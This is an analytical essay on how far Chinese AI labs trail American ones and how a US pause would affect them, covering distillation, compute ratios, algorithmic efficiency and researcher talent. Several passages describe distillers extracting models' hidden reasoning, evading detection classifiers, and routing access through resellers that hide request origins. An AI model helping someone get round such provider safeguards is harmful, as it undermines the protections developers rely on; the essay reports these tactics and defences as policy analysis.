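Chinese labs have far fewer chips than American ones, yet their models are only about seven months behind, partly because they learn from American models. This may save them one to seven months. If the high estimates are right, Chinese labs would be about a year behind on their own, and an American pause would slow them considerably. If the low ones are right, a pause would slow them only a little.

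In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide China's AI capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, staff and data, and a part that comes from the United States. The American part comes through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training tasks, espionage and Chinese researchers' use of American models. A pause would not affect the homegrown part but would gradually cut off much of the American part. They think distillation deserves the most attention, because its effect may be large and American companies can do something about it.

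### How distillation works

A developer chooses a skill that its own model lacks, such as finding bugs in large programs, and collects many problems that require it. It sends these to a stronger model, called the teacher, usually through an API. This is a paid interface that lets other companies' software use the model. The developer discards the bad answers and trains its own model, called the student, to predict the remaining answers word by word. Afterwards the student can do some of what the teacher does, at least on similar problems.

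Google researchers developed distillation in 2015. In their version, the student model learned the probabilities that the teacher model assigned to every possible answer. An API doesn't reveal these probabilities, so Chinese labs can copy only the finished text. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* therefore describes the modern method as making synthetic data, which AI developers do every day. Google, for example, trains its small Gemini Flash models on the output of larger Gemini models. Distillation becomes adversarial when a lab copies a rival's model against the rival's terms of use. Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, would rather call this abuse or jailbreaking, so that governments don't restrict a standard technique.

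Distillation saves a lab much of the compute used in reinforcement learning, where a model may fail at a hard problem many times before it succeeds. A lab that copies a successful solution doesn't have to run the failed attempts that came before it.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the American think tank CNAS, describes three other uses of a stronger model. A lab can trick the model into revealing its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that American companies usually hide. It can also have the model remove errors and duplicates from training data, or grade the student model's work during reinforcement learning. Some of that work is too complex for a simple program to grade. For example, only a very capable model can judge whether the student model has translated a large program into another language without breaking any of its features.

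The student model still needs chips. Its final ability depends on how many answers the lab collects and how much compute the lab has for training, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Other ways to save effort

Chinese labs can also wait for prices to fall. American labs pay a premium for the newest specialised data and reinforcement learning environments, and suppliers often sell the same material more widely a few months later. In a hypothetical from ChinaTalk, one of two identical labs waits and pays a tenth of the price. It gets the same training results as the other lab and has money left for other things.

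Labs also save effort once they know that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first one did. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published only some of the details. Several labs built their own reasoning models after OpenAI released the first one, o1.

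Some knowledge leaks through theft. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, lists three recent cases. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and took information about its methods. In January 2026, a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee from China, of taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. In April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American labs. It is unclear whether a Chinese lab benefited from any of these thefts. A lab would gain much more from a stolen finished model, because it could run and modify the model.

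### The scale of the copying

Anthropic published three sets of accusations in 2026. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* lists the exchanges from the first two by company, and Hindustan Times reports the total from the third.

| Anthropic's disclosure | Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million |
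| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | over 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | five Chinese companies | over 180 million |

The September total covers five months and probably includes some of the exchanges from June, so adding the rows together would probably count some exchanges twice. According to ChinaTalk, Alibaba's campaign accounted for about 151 million of the exchanges in the September total and focused on programming and other long tasks.

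Lambert estimated that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (words or word fragments), which would put the February campaigns at 150 to 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek needed only about 6.4 billion tokens of example solutions for R1, its early 2025 model, according to an Epoch AI estimate that CNAS cites. If the later exchanges were equally long, the September total would be 1.8 to 4.5 trillion tokens, 280 to 700 times as many as R1 used.

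Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were probably the work of a small team and would have made almost no difference to its next model. MiniMax copied on a much larger scale and seemed to value the newest model most. When Anthropic released a model in the middle of its campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. A pause would end the supply of such new models.

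These numbers come from a company that wants Congress to act against distillation, and SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified them, but OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents, which found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. Chinese companies use American models to produce training data and have built software to automate the process. Much of this work goes into small, cheap models for uses such as manufacturing, so the review is only partial evidence of how China's best models keep up.

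Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials complained in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. Several leading Chinese labs deny that copying explains their progress.

### How much the copying helps

In a published experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a well-known mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. This shows that a weak model can learn a great deal from a strong one. But the strong model was DeepSeek's own, and the experiment did not test how much a Chinese model already near the frontier gains from Claude.

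A direct test would require a Chinese lab to train the same large model twice, with and without the copied data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the models nor the data, and that each training run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark results cannot settle the question either. Chinese models do relatively well on science and programming and worse on abstract puzzles, which could be because they copied the skills that are easiest to copy or because Chinese labs put their limited resources into useful skills.

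The history of the gap is just as ambiguous. SCSP's rough readings of Epoch's index put the gap at 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 points in November 2025. Chinese labs fell further behind between January and November 2025 even though they had stronger American models to copy by the end of that period.

ByteDance's experience is the closest thing to a real-world test. In July, its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not distill other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, The Information reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost gave another reason, that a lab copying Claude can catch up with it but will struggle to overtake it. Zhang acknowledged that the decision was causing ByteDance to fall behind. This suggests that copying is valuable,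 although he might also have welcomed an explanation for a disappointing model.

### The Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute for Progress calculated how far behind Chinese labs should be, given their chips, and how much copying narrows that gap. According to ChinaTalk's account, the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese labs, even counting chips the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this should put the American labs about 13 months ahead, or 3.25 months for each doubling of compute.

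The institute then used evidence such as DeepSeek's R1 experiments to estimate that adversarial distillation reduces the 13-month gap by about 6.5 months. That helps a Chinese lab about as much as having four times as many chips would. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the seven-month average gap that Epoch AI measured by a different method.

The match is encouraging, but it depends heavily on the compute ratio. Sixteen to one is plausible for individual labs, but the ratio between the two countries as a whole is about six to one if China keeps its rented chips and nine to one without them. Using the same 3.25 months per doubling, the table shows how much help China would need from the United States at each ratio to be only seven months behind.

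| American advantage in compute | Lead it should produce | American help needed to explain a seven-month gap | Equivalent increase in China's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 1 | 8.4 months | 1.4 months | 1.3 times |
| 9 to 1 | 10.3 months | 3.3 months | 2 times |
| 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6 months | 3.6 times |

A ratio between labs suits the question better than a national ratio, because a single lab trains each model. However, a Chinese lab with fewer customers might put a larger share of its chips into its best model. That would make the effective ratio smaller than 16 to 1 and could put it in the middle of the table.

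The rate of 3.25 months per doubling is also uncertain. If a lab's compute grew as fast as worldwide sales of AI computing power, about 2.5-fold a year, it would gain 1.3 doublings a year, or a little over four months of progress. Better methods and data would have to supply the other eight months of each year's progress. That is possible, and it would help explain why a lab with few chips can stay close behind, since a follower can copy methods and data.

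ChinaTalk makes two adjustments, one that lowers the estimated benefit of copying and one that raises it. It adds two months to the measured gap to account for American models that companies have finished but not released. If the true gap is nine months, a 13-month compute lead would leave only four months to be explained by copying of all kinds. But ChinaTalk also suspects that fast-following is worth more than 6.5 months, because the institute counted only distillation, not cheap second-hand data or leaked methods. Both adjustments can be right only if Chinese labs would be well over a year behind on their own.

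Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. Hindustan Times, which reports his view, puts the current gap at three to six months, so losing distillation could add up to about six months. This agrees with the Institute for Progress, but it is his judgement, not a separate measurement.

### Why some researchers think the effect is smaller

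Lambert does not think distillation is crucial to Chinese labs' post-training, and he doubts that anyone could easily measure its effect in months. In reinforcement learning, a model must learn from its own attempts, because another model's attempts do not show which of its own habits work. Producing those attempts takes most of the compute, and the lab has to do it on its own chips. Reinforcement learning now takes up more than half of American companies' compute, so the part of training that a lab can copy may be getting less important.

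Copied solutions still help at the beginning of reinforcement learning, because a model that never solves a problem never receives a reward and has nothing to learn from. But labs can get past this obstacle without copying. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning without example solutions, and it worked, although less efficiently. American labs also pay human experts large sums to write solutions, and China has many people who could write them too. If Chinese labs lost access to Claude, they could probably replace much of what it gave them, but at a higher price and with some delay.

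Training on another model's answers can also make a model worse, and researchers have often seen this happen for reasons they did not expect. A lab with billions of copied tokens still has to work out which ones help.

This case is weaker for grading. A student model must make its own attempts, but another model can grade them, and Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude in this way. Good grading matters more as tasks get longer, because simple checks no longer catch every mistake. Chinese labs could therefore depend more on American models for grading even as copied answers become less useful.

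Two experts who testified before Congress in April took a middle position, though neither gave a number. Toner, the head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, said that distillation clearly helps but is probably not the main reason Chinese labs can follow so closely. Kyle Chan said that it can improve a model only to a limited extent.

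Dependence also varies between companies. The blog Interconnected argued that start-ups copy because they lack good data, while labs inside large technology companies can use data from the group's other businesses. At the time, Anthropic had not accused any of the large companies, but it has since named Alibaba as by far the biggest copier. Having plenty of its own data evidently does not stop a company from copying. The large companies may still find it easier to manage without American models, as ByteDance is trying to do.

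The evidence makes a value of three to six months more likely than one month or a full year. The upper end of that range holds only if the sixteen-fold ratio is right. One month is hard to reconcile with the money and effort Chinese companies have put into copying, or with Zhang's admission.

### The defences of autumn 2026

In the spring, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about suspicious activity through the Frontier Model Forum to counter distillation, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fudan University. In the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic moved to fix a flaw, discovered in August, that had let Chinese firms see their models' hidden reasoning. Both companies now check any reasoning that customers send back through the API and use classifiers to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude recognises as distillation and refuses.

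OpenAI reports that its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in less than 1%. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers now collect 90 to 99% less data. Hindustan Times reports that the measures might cost Anthropic 5 to 7% of its revenue, which suggests the company takes the problem seriously.

Even a 90% fall could leave a useful number of exchanges. The five companies in the September report had collected about 36 million a month. A tenth of that would be 3.6 million, slightly more than Moonshot's entire campaign in the February disclosure. A 99% fall would leave about 360,000 a month, too few for large-scale copying to be practical. These totals assume that the percentages apply to the number of exchanges.

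Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around the measures. Many Chinese users reach Claude through transfer stations, services that resell access through overseas accounts and hide where requests come from. Some of these services also sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data. Models on American cloud platforms are harder to monitor. Amazon promises its cloud customers not to share their requests with the company that made the model, so Anthropic may see little of how Claude is used there.

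ChinaTalk describes research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Student models trained on these reconstructions improved dramatically. Hiding the reasoning also protects some skills better than others. In programming, customers must be able to see the model's actions, such as which files it edits and which tests it runs. A Chinese lab can record these actions, run the code to check it, and train on what works. Chinese labs appear to have copied programming more than any other skill, and it matters most for automating AI research.

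It is too early to see the full effect of the defences in the gap. The American companies strengthened them only weeks before Washington restricted chip rentals, so any slowdown in Chinese models could have either cause. Even if Chinese models stopped improving altogether, the gap would grow by only one month each month. If distillation were worth six months and the defences had ended it completely in October, the gap could not have reached 13 months before the spring of 2027. Chinese labs also keep the data they have already collected and can copy one another's models.

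### What would be left to copy during a pause

Chinese labs could keep learning from every American model released before a pause began. During a pause on training, American companies would probably run those models for more customers, since they would have spare chips and need the revenue. They might also become less willing to give up revenue to block customers who use the models' outputs to train competing ones, unless their government required it. This copying could therefore continue, and perhaps grow, until Chinese models were about as good as the best public American ones.

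After that, there would be nothing better to copy. New environments and published methods from American labs would also become rarer, depending on how much research the pause allowed. American companies might have stronger unreleased models, but a Chinese lab would have to steal those.

The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese labs are 6.5 months behind with distillation and would be 13 months behind without it. If so, at their recent pace they would match the best American models 6.5 months into a pause. With only their own chips, data and methods, they would have taken 13 months to reach that level. They would therefore make little further progress between those dates, and China would take a clear lead only in the pause's second year. If copying were worth only 1.4 months, the lowest value in the table, the delay between catching up and taking the lead would almost disappear.

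The delay would probably be shorter than this simple calculation suggests. A model that has learned from copied solutions can solve more problems at the start of reinforcement learning, so a lab can use it to make its own discoveries. CNAS describes how each such gain feeds into the next round of training. A model can also surpass the teacher model whose outputs it learned from. Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet was once better than Claude Opus, which Lambert attributes largely to how well Anthropic had trained Sonnet on outputs from versions of Opus.

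Chinese labs could also become less dependent before a pause began. If American defences work, Chinese companies will have a reason to pay their own experts, build their own environments and follow ByteDance's example. They would be weaker at first, but a later American pause would slow them less. Hindustan Times suggests that American labs may come to regret cutting off their rivals for this reason. If a pause began in 2027, most Chinese labs would probably still rely on American models, but they might not if it began several years later.

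## Can better algorithms make up for fewer chips?

Chinese labs can partly make up for having fewer chips by using them more efficiently. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls several-fold each year, so a lab with a sixteenth of its rival's compute can eventually match the rival's present model. American labs also benefit from better methods and apply them to more chips, so efficiency alone is unlikely to put China ahead while both countries keep advancing their models. A pause would change this, because American capabilities would stay fixed and China would only have to reach them.

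### What researchers measure

When a new method lets a developer train an equally good model with half the compute, the developer's algorithmic efficiency doubles. For training, this has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. The term is a little misleading because it also covers gains from better training data. Researchers usually estimate the rate of progress by choosing a level of capability and tracking how the compute used to train models that reach it has fallen over time.

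OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Nanochat, a recent model by the programmer Andrej Karpathy, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a post sceptical of claims of rapid progress, guesses that cheaper hardware explains a six-fold saving and that better data, methods and engineering explain the remaining hundred-fold. If so, better data, methods and engineering alone nearly halved the cost each year, on average, over seven years.

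Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Frontier progress is how quickly better methods improve the best models, not counting gains from extra compute. Catch-up is probably faster, because a follower knows that the goal is possible and can train on a stronger model's outputs. Frontier progress is also harder to measure, because researchers have to guess how well an old method would have worked with far more compute than anyone used for it. A country outside a pause would progress at roughly the catch-up rate until it caught up, and at the frontier rate after that.

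### Three times a year, or sixty

The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which fitted a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed in pre-training fell about 3-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 64). Ho has since acknowledged a serious objection by the researcher Parker Whitfill, that the statistical model wrongly assumed all labs had equally good methods at any given time. This could have made progress look much faster than it was.

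Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind Epoch's capability index to estimate that the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls about 6-fold a year. They modeled capability as C = k × ln F + b, where F is the training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared small and large models from the same family, whose developers used the same recipe for each. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

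The answer depends heavily on k, which this calculation estimates from only twelve models. The second of the three Llama generations alone gives a rate of 4, and the newest alone gives 20. The full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

The highest rates come from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. For each of a series of score thresholds on the Artificial Analysis index, Scher identified the models that had reached the threshold with less compute than any before them, and drew a line through them to see how fast the requirement was falling. The median of these lines gives a 16-fold fall each year, and an average using Scher's own weights gives almost 60-fold.

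The estimates vary widely by threshold. The compute needed to reach one threshold fell by a factor of two a year, while for another it fell by a factor of 30,000. The second trend starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same threshold with much less about a week later, too soon for better methods to explain the difference. When a reader objected that such wasteful models were driving the result, Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama model. The average yearly fall dropped to a factor of 44, while the median stayed at 16.

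Other objections are harder to answer by removing a model or two. Newer developers may train towards the tests, which makes their models look more efficient than they are. Many newer models also reason at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use. In Scher's own example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a tenth of the training compute of a model the company had released seven and a half months earlier, and overtook it. But the newer model writes so much more text per answer that it is more expensive to run. A country short of chips would therefore save less compute than the training figures suggest.

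Scher does not fully trust the 60-fold figure either. His overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Ho's February 2026 guess, which also counts post-training, was 10-fold, with an interval from 2 to 50.

The newest estimate is much lower, with better data and model designs together improving efficiency about 1.57-fold a year. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using one published recipe and one public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold.

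This is an experiment, so it avoids many of the guesses in the other studies, but its models were tiny. Training them took at most 10^19 operations, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the largest training runs above 10^26. The tests were easy multiple-choice questions, and the experiment left out reinforcement learning and synthetic data, two of the main sources of recent gains. Its result is probably a lower bound on progress at the frontier. For a follower, a rate between 3-fold and 20-fold a year seems more likely than either extreme.

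### How long a sixteen-fold gap lasts

Suppose a Chinese lab has a sixteenth of the compute that an American lab used for its best model, and never gets any more. If the compute needed to train an equal model falls r-fold each year, the Chinese lab can train one after 12 × ln 16 ÷ ln r months. The last column uses a six-fold gap instead, which is roughly the gap between the two countries if China keeps its rented chips.

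| Source of the rate | Fall in compute needed, per year | Months to close a 16-fold gap | Months to close a 6-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel and Han, small models | 1.57-fold | 74 | 48 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 study | 3-fold | 30 | 20 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 19 | 12 |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI, 2026 | 10-fold | 14 | 9 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 12 | 8 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 8 | 5 |

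These numbers are not forecasts. Chinese models already match American ones after about seven months, sooner than even the fastest rate would allow for a sixteen-fold gap. One reason is that the follower also gets more chips. If a Chinese lab's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, as worldwide sales of AI computing power have, the wait would shrink from 30 months to about 17 at a 3-fold rate, and from 19 months to 12 at a 6-fold rate.

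The starting ratio may also be wrong, because a lab can put a large share of its chips into one model. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute used for OpenAI's o1, though its number for o1 is a guess. With a six-fold gap and Chinese compute growing 2.5-fold a year, a seven-month lag would require efficiency to improve about 9-fold a year, close to Ho's guess. The estimates are therefore compatible, but all of them are uncertain, so this doesn't confirm them.

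The formula also treats efficiency as improving on a fixed schedule, whatever anyone does. But a lab has to find or copy each improvement, and some improvements need large experiments. The faster rates in particular come from a period when followers always had stronger models to learn from.

### Why efficiency rarely closes the gap by itself

While both sides keep working, lower compute requirements do not necessarily help the follower overtake. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains that they let more developers afford a given capability, but also give every developer a better model for the same money. A smaller developer therefore reaches a dangerous capability some time after the largest one, which by then has a more capable model.

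In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho argues that a lab with few chips can overtake a lab with many only if it gains much more from efficiency improvements. If a new method helps both labs equally, a ten-fold gap in compute remains ten-fold. Gaps this large exist. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Ho thinks a lab with few chips could narrow the gap several-fold by training on a stronger model's outputs, but probably couldn't close it. He also considers whether the lab could copy its rival's methods. The rival can copy it in return, though, and even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying has not removed their need for research compute.

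The lab could take the lead only by developing better methods of its own. Having fewer chips might help, since a lab with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails. But most compute at AI companies goes into experiments, and a lab with more compute can run more of them. Ho notes that OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern language models, the rules for scaling them up, and reasoning models.

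### What DeepSeek's inventions show

DeepSeek is the obvious Chinese candidate to surpass American labs at inventing algorithms, and Ho names two of its methods as evidence of excellent research judgement. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses what a model stores about the text it has already read. A 2019 method also reduced this memory use but made models worse, and MLA recovered most of the loss. MLA may be especially useful on Chinese chips, which are short of fast memory. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) simplifies reinforcement learning by scoring each of a model's attempts against its other attempts at the same problem.

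DeepSeek nevertheless built mostly on other people's work. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 17 pre-training innovations in DeepSeek's V3 model, of which DeepSeek developed five. Barnett, a MIRI researcher, thinks even this overstates DeepSeek's share, because developers tend to cite their own research.

DeepSeek also published its methods, so American labs could use them on far more chips. It is unclear whether they did. Ho says the big labs still follow open research but gives no example of one adopting a DeepSeek method, and the leading American labs reveal too little about their training for outsiders to check. However, Chinese models fell further behind on Epoch's index in the months after R1 appeared, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting Chinese advantage in methods.

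### Whether new methods need large experiments

A shortage of chips would hurt China more if researchers could discover better methods only by running huge experiments. According to Epoch's 2024 study, language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce this gain by adding and removing the main innovations in small models. Even after including published estimates for innovations they did not test, they could explain less than a 100-fold improvement.

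Much of the missing gain appeared only as the models grew. The transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, needed about an eighth of the compute of the older LSTM design to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 models, the researchers estimated that switching to transformers had cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. They concluded that larger developers gain more from the same invention, and that limits on compute could slow both the discovery of new methods and the benefits from them.

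The study's experiments used less than a thousandth of the compute of the 2023 models it describes, so its conclusions rest on a long extrapolation. It also does not cover reasoning models. But people who train large models describe the same problem. Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

Barnett doubts that export controls will slow a rival state's progress in algorithms. He estimated the compute used in the original research behind 36 innovations and found that a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. If his trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s, which is under 0.1% of the 1.8 million that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

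But he counted only the experiments that researchers reported, leaving out failed attempts and most later tests on large models. So the two studies are fairly consistent. A Chinese lab probably has enough chips to test almost any single idea, but it can test fewer ideas at once and fewer at the scale where the biggest gains appear.

### What a pause would change

Ho's condition would not apply during a pause, because a Chinese lab can catch up with a fixed target without gaining more from efficiency than an American one. It only needs the compute required to reach that target to keep falling. The table's shorter times would matter most if the pause also covered American research, because Chinese labs would then be the only ones turning new methods into better models.

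If the rule covered only large training runs, American researchers would keep finding better methods, and any they published would immediately help Chinese labs. The paused labs would therefore have a reason to publish less, and governments might ask them to.

If the pause also banned large experiments, only Chinese labs could check which ideas work at scale. Those labs might stop publishing their methods and releasing their models openly, as many do now while they are behind, because a lab in the lead would have more to lose by sharing. Alibaba already keeps its best models closed.

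More efficient algorithms also weaken any pause that relies on a fixed limit on compute. If the compute needed to train a given model falls 6-fold a year, then after one year a developer within the limit can train a model that would previously have needed six times as much. To hold capabilities constant, a government would have to cut the limit to a sixth of its previous level every year. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that such limits would eventually become unworkable, for example if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model.

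Once a Chinese lab caught up, it would lose the advantages of following, such as having better models to copy. On Ho and colleagues' scale, better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year if training compute stayed the same, compared with 0.55 for frontier models that also get more compute. Without more chips, the lab would therefore advance at roughly half the usual frontier speed, although the uncertainty is large. When American labs restarted, they could apply their own new methods, and any that Chinese labs had published, to several times as many chips as Chinese labs had. China could keep its lead for long only if it had found better methods and kept them secret.

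## Would a shortage of researchers slow China down?

Finding better methods takes skilled researchers, and China has plenty of them. More than half of the world's leading AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees there, and most of those now work there. Chinese labs are small and pay far less than American ones, but they lack chips more than staff. A pause might lead some researchers in the United States to move to China, but probably too few and too late to change much within a year.

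### Where the leading researchers come from

Analysts who count top AI researchers usually start from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that accepts roughly a fifth to a quarter of the papers it receives. The Paulson Institute, an American organisation, first did this for the 2019 conference. Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* continues the series. Its authors, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 people who wrote papers for the 2025 conference. They treated the country of a researcher's undergraduate degree as the country of origin. The 2019 numbers below come from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

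| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of Chinese origin | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Authors working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Authors working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Chinese-origin authors who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

NeurIPS had only 9,617 authors in 2022 and has grown since. If the samples are representative, the number of authors working in the United States roughly doubled in three years, to about 8,700, even though the American share fell. The number working in China quadrupled, to about 10,500.

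China's lead on this count probably overstates its lead in people who can train a frontier model. The sample contains too many academics and too few people from industry, as Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* notes. Its largest employer was Google in 2022 and is now Peking University. American labs publish little about how they train their best models, so some of their strongest staff may never appear at the conference.

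The supply of new researchers also favours China. According to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), China produces more graduates in AI-related subjects than the United States, at both bachelor's and doctoral level, and the number is growing faster. China also relies little on foreign researchers, since 97% of the sampled researchers working there took their first degree there.

### The 87 who stayed

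Qian argues that a few famous returnees do not amount to a brain drain, and cites a finding that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. The finding comes from Sheehan and Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment. They took the 100 people in the Paulson Institute's sample of 675 authors from 2019 who had a Chinese undergraduate degree and did research in the United States, and looked up where each of them worked six years later.

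Of the 100 researchers, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities and three to other countries. On average, fewer than two per hundred left for China each year, in a period that included visa restrictions, a pandemic and a series of prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for American companies, 40 were professors, and six were still doctoral students or postdocs.

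The sample covers only people who had already reached the United States by 2019, so it can't show whether younger researchers still want to come. The ten who left were also unusually influential. Two founded companies and two took senior jobs at large technology companies. One founder, Yang Zhilin, had done a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned in 2023 to start Moonshot.

### Fewer people are arriving

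Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the number of AI specialists moving to the United States each year has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. For every 100 who moved in 2017, about 55 moved in the year before last and 11 in the last year, so roughly half of the fall since 2017 came in a single year. A fall that sudden could reverse if its cause were temporary, such as a change in visa rules. Fortune (2026) reports that more researchers still enter the United States than leave it.

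The Carnegie Endowment figures look much healthier for the United States, with a net American gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and a net Chinese loss of 1,729, because they include moves made in earlier years. Each figure is the number of sampled researchers who work in a country minus the number who took their first degree there, so someone who moved in 2010 still counts. Earlier moves also count in the ratio of Chinese-origin researchers in the United States to American-origin researchers in China, which has fallen from 46 to 1 in 2022 to 30 to 1. The United States relies partly on researchers who arrived in earlier years, and they would still be there during a pause of a year or two.

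Beijing has also made it harder for top AI staff to leave the country. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that key AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad (*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, The Straits Times). By September the government had begun to apply the requirement to some spouses and children, even for short trips (*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, The Business Times, 2026). Rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

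Officials had become more worried about losing staff after Meta bought Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, for $2 billion. Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase. Nobody outside the government knows how many people the travel rules cover. The rules will keep some researchers in China. But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* points out that they may also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from going home and push ambitious young engineers to leave before they are important enough for the rules to apply to them.

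### Small labs and low pay

At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic, according to Qian. She estimates that pay at leading Chinese labs is roughly an eighth of the American level. American companies can pay more because investors give them more. Fortune reports that private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China.

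Total headcount probably exaggerates the difference in research staff, because it includes sales, legal and support teams. The blogger afraw, in *Topology of "China AI"*, guesses that the core model teams at DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen have perhaps 100 to 200 people each, similar to those at OpenAI or Anthropic. The American teams may well be larger than that.

The two comparisons give very different estimates of chips per person. If DeepSeek has a sixteenth of Anthropic's chips, the ratio between top labs that the Institute for Progress uses, it has slightly more chips per employee than Anthropic. But if the two core teams are the same size, each DeepSeek researcher has a sixteenth as many chips as an Anthropic researcher.

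### People or chips

In either case, chips are the more likely constraint. A lab with few chips has little reason to hire researchers who would spend their time waiting to run experiments, which could explain why DeepSeek is so small. The low pay fits this explanation too. If good researchers were the main constraint, Chinese labs would bid up their pay, although the shortage of investment also holds pay down.

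Economists often describe research as something produced by people and equipment. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab's research output is proportional to the square root of the product of its staff and its compute, so that both matter equally. Hiring 20% more researchers would then increase its output by about 10%, while doubling its chips would increase it by about 41%. But if every researcher is already waiting for chips, hiring more adds almost nothing.

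Hindustan Times also considers chips the main driver of AI progress and writes that "brainpower only goes so far". Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* instead attributes China's success to cultural and structural conditions, "not chips or subsidies", and describes the DeepSeek team of January 2025 as entirely educated in China.

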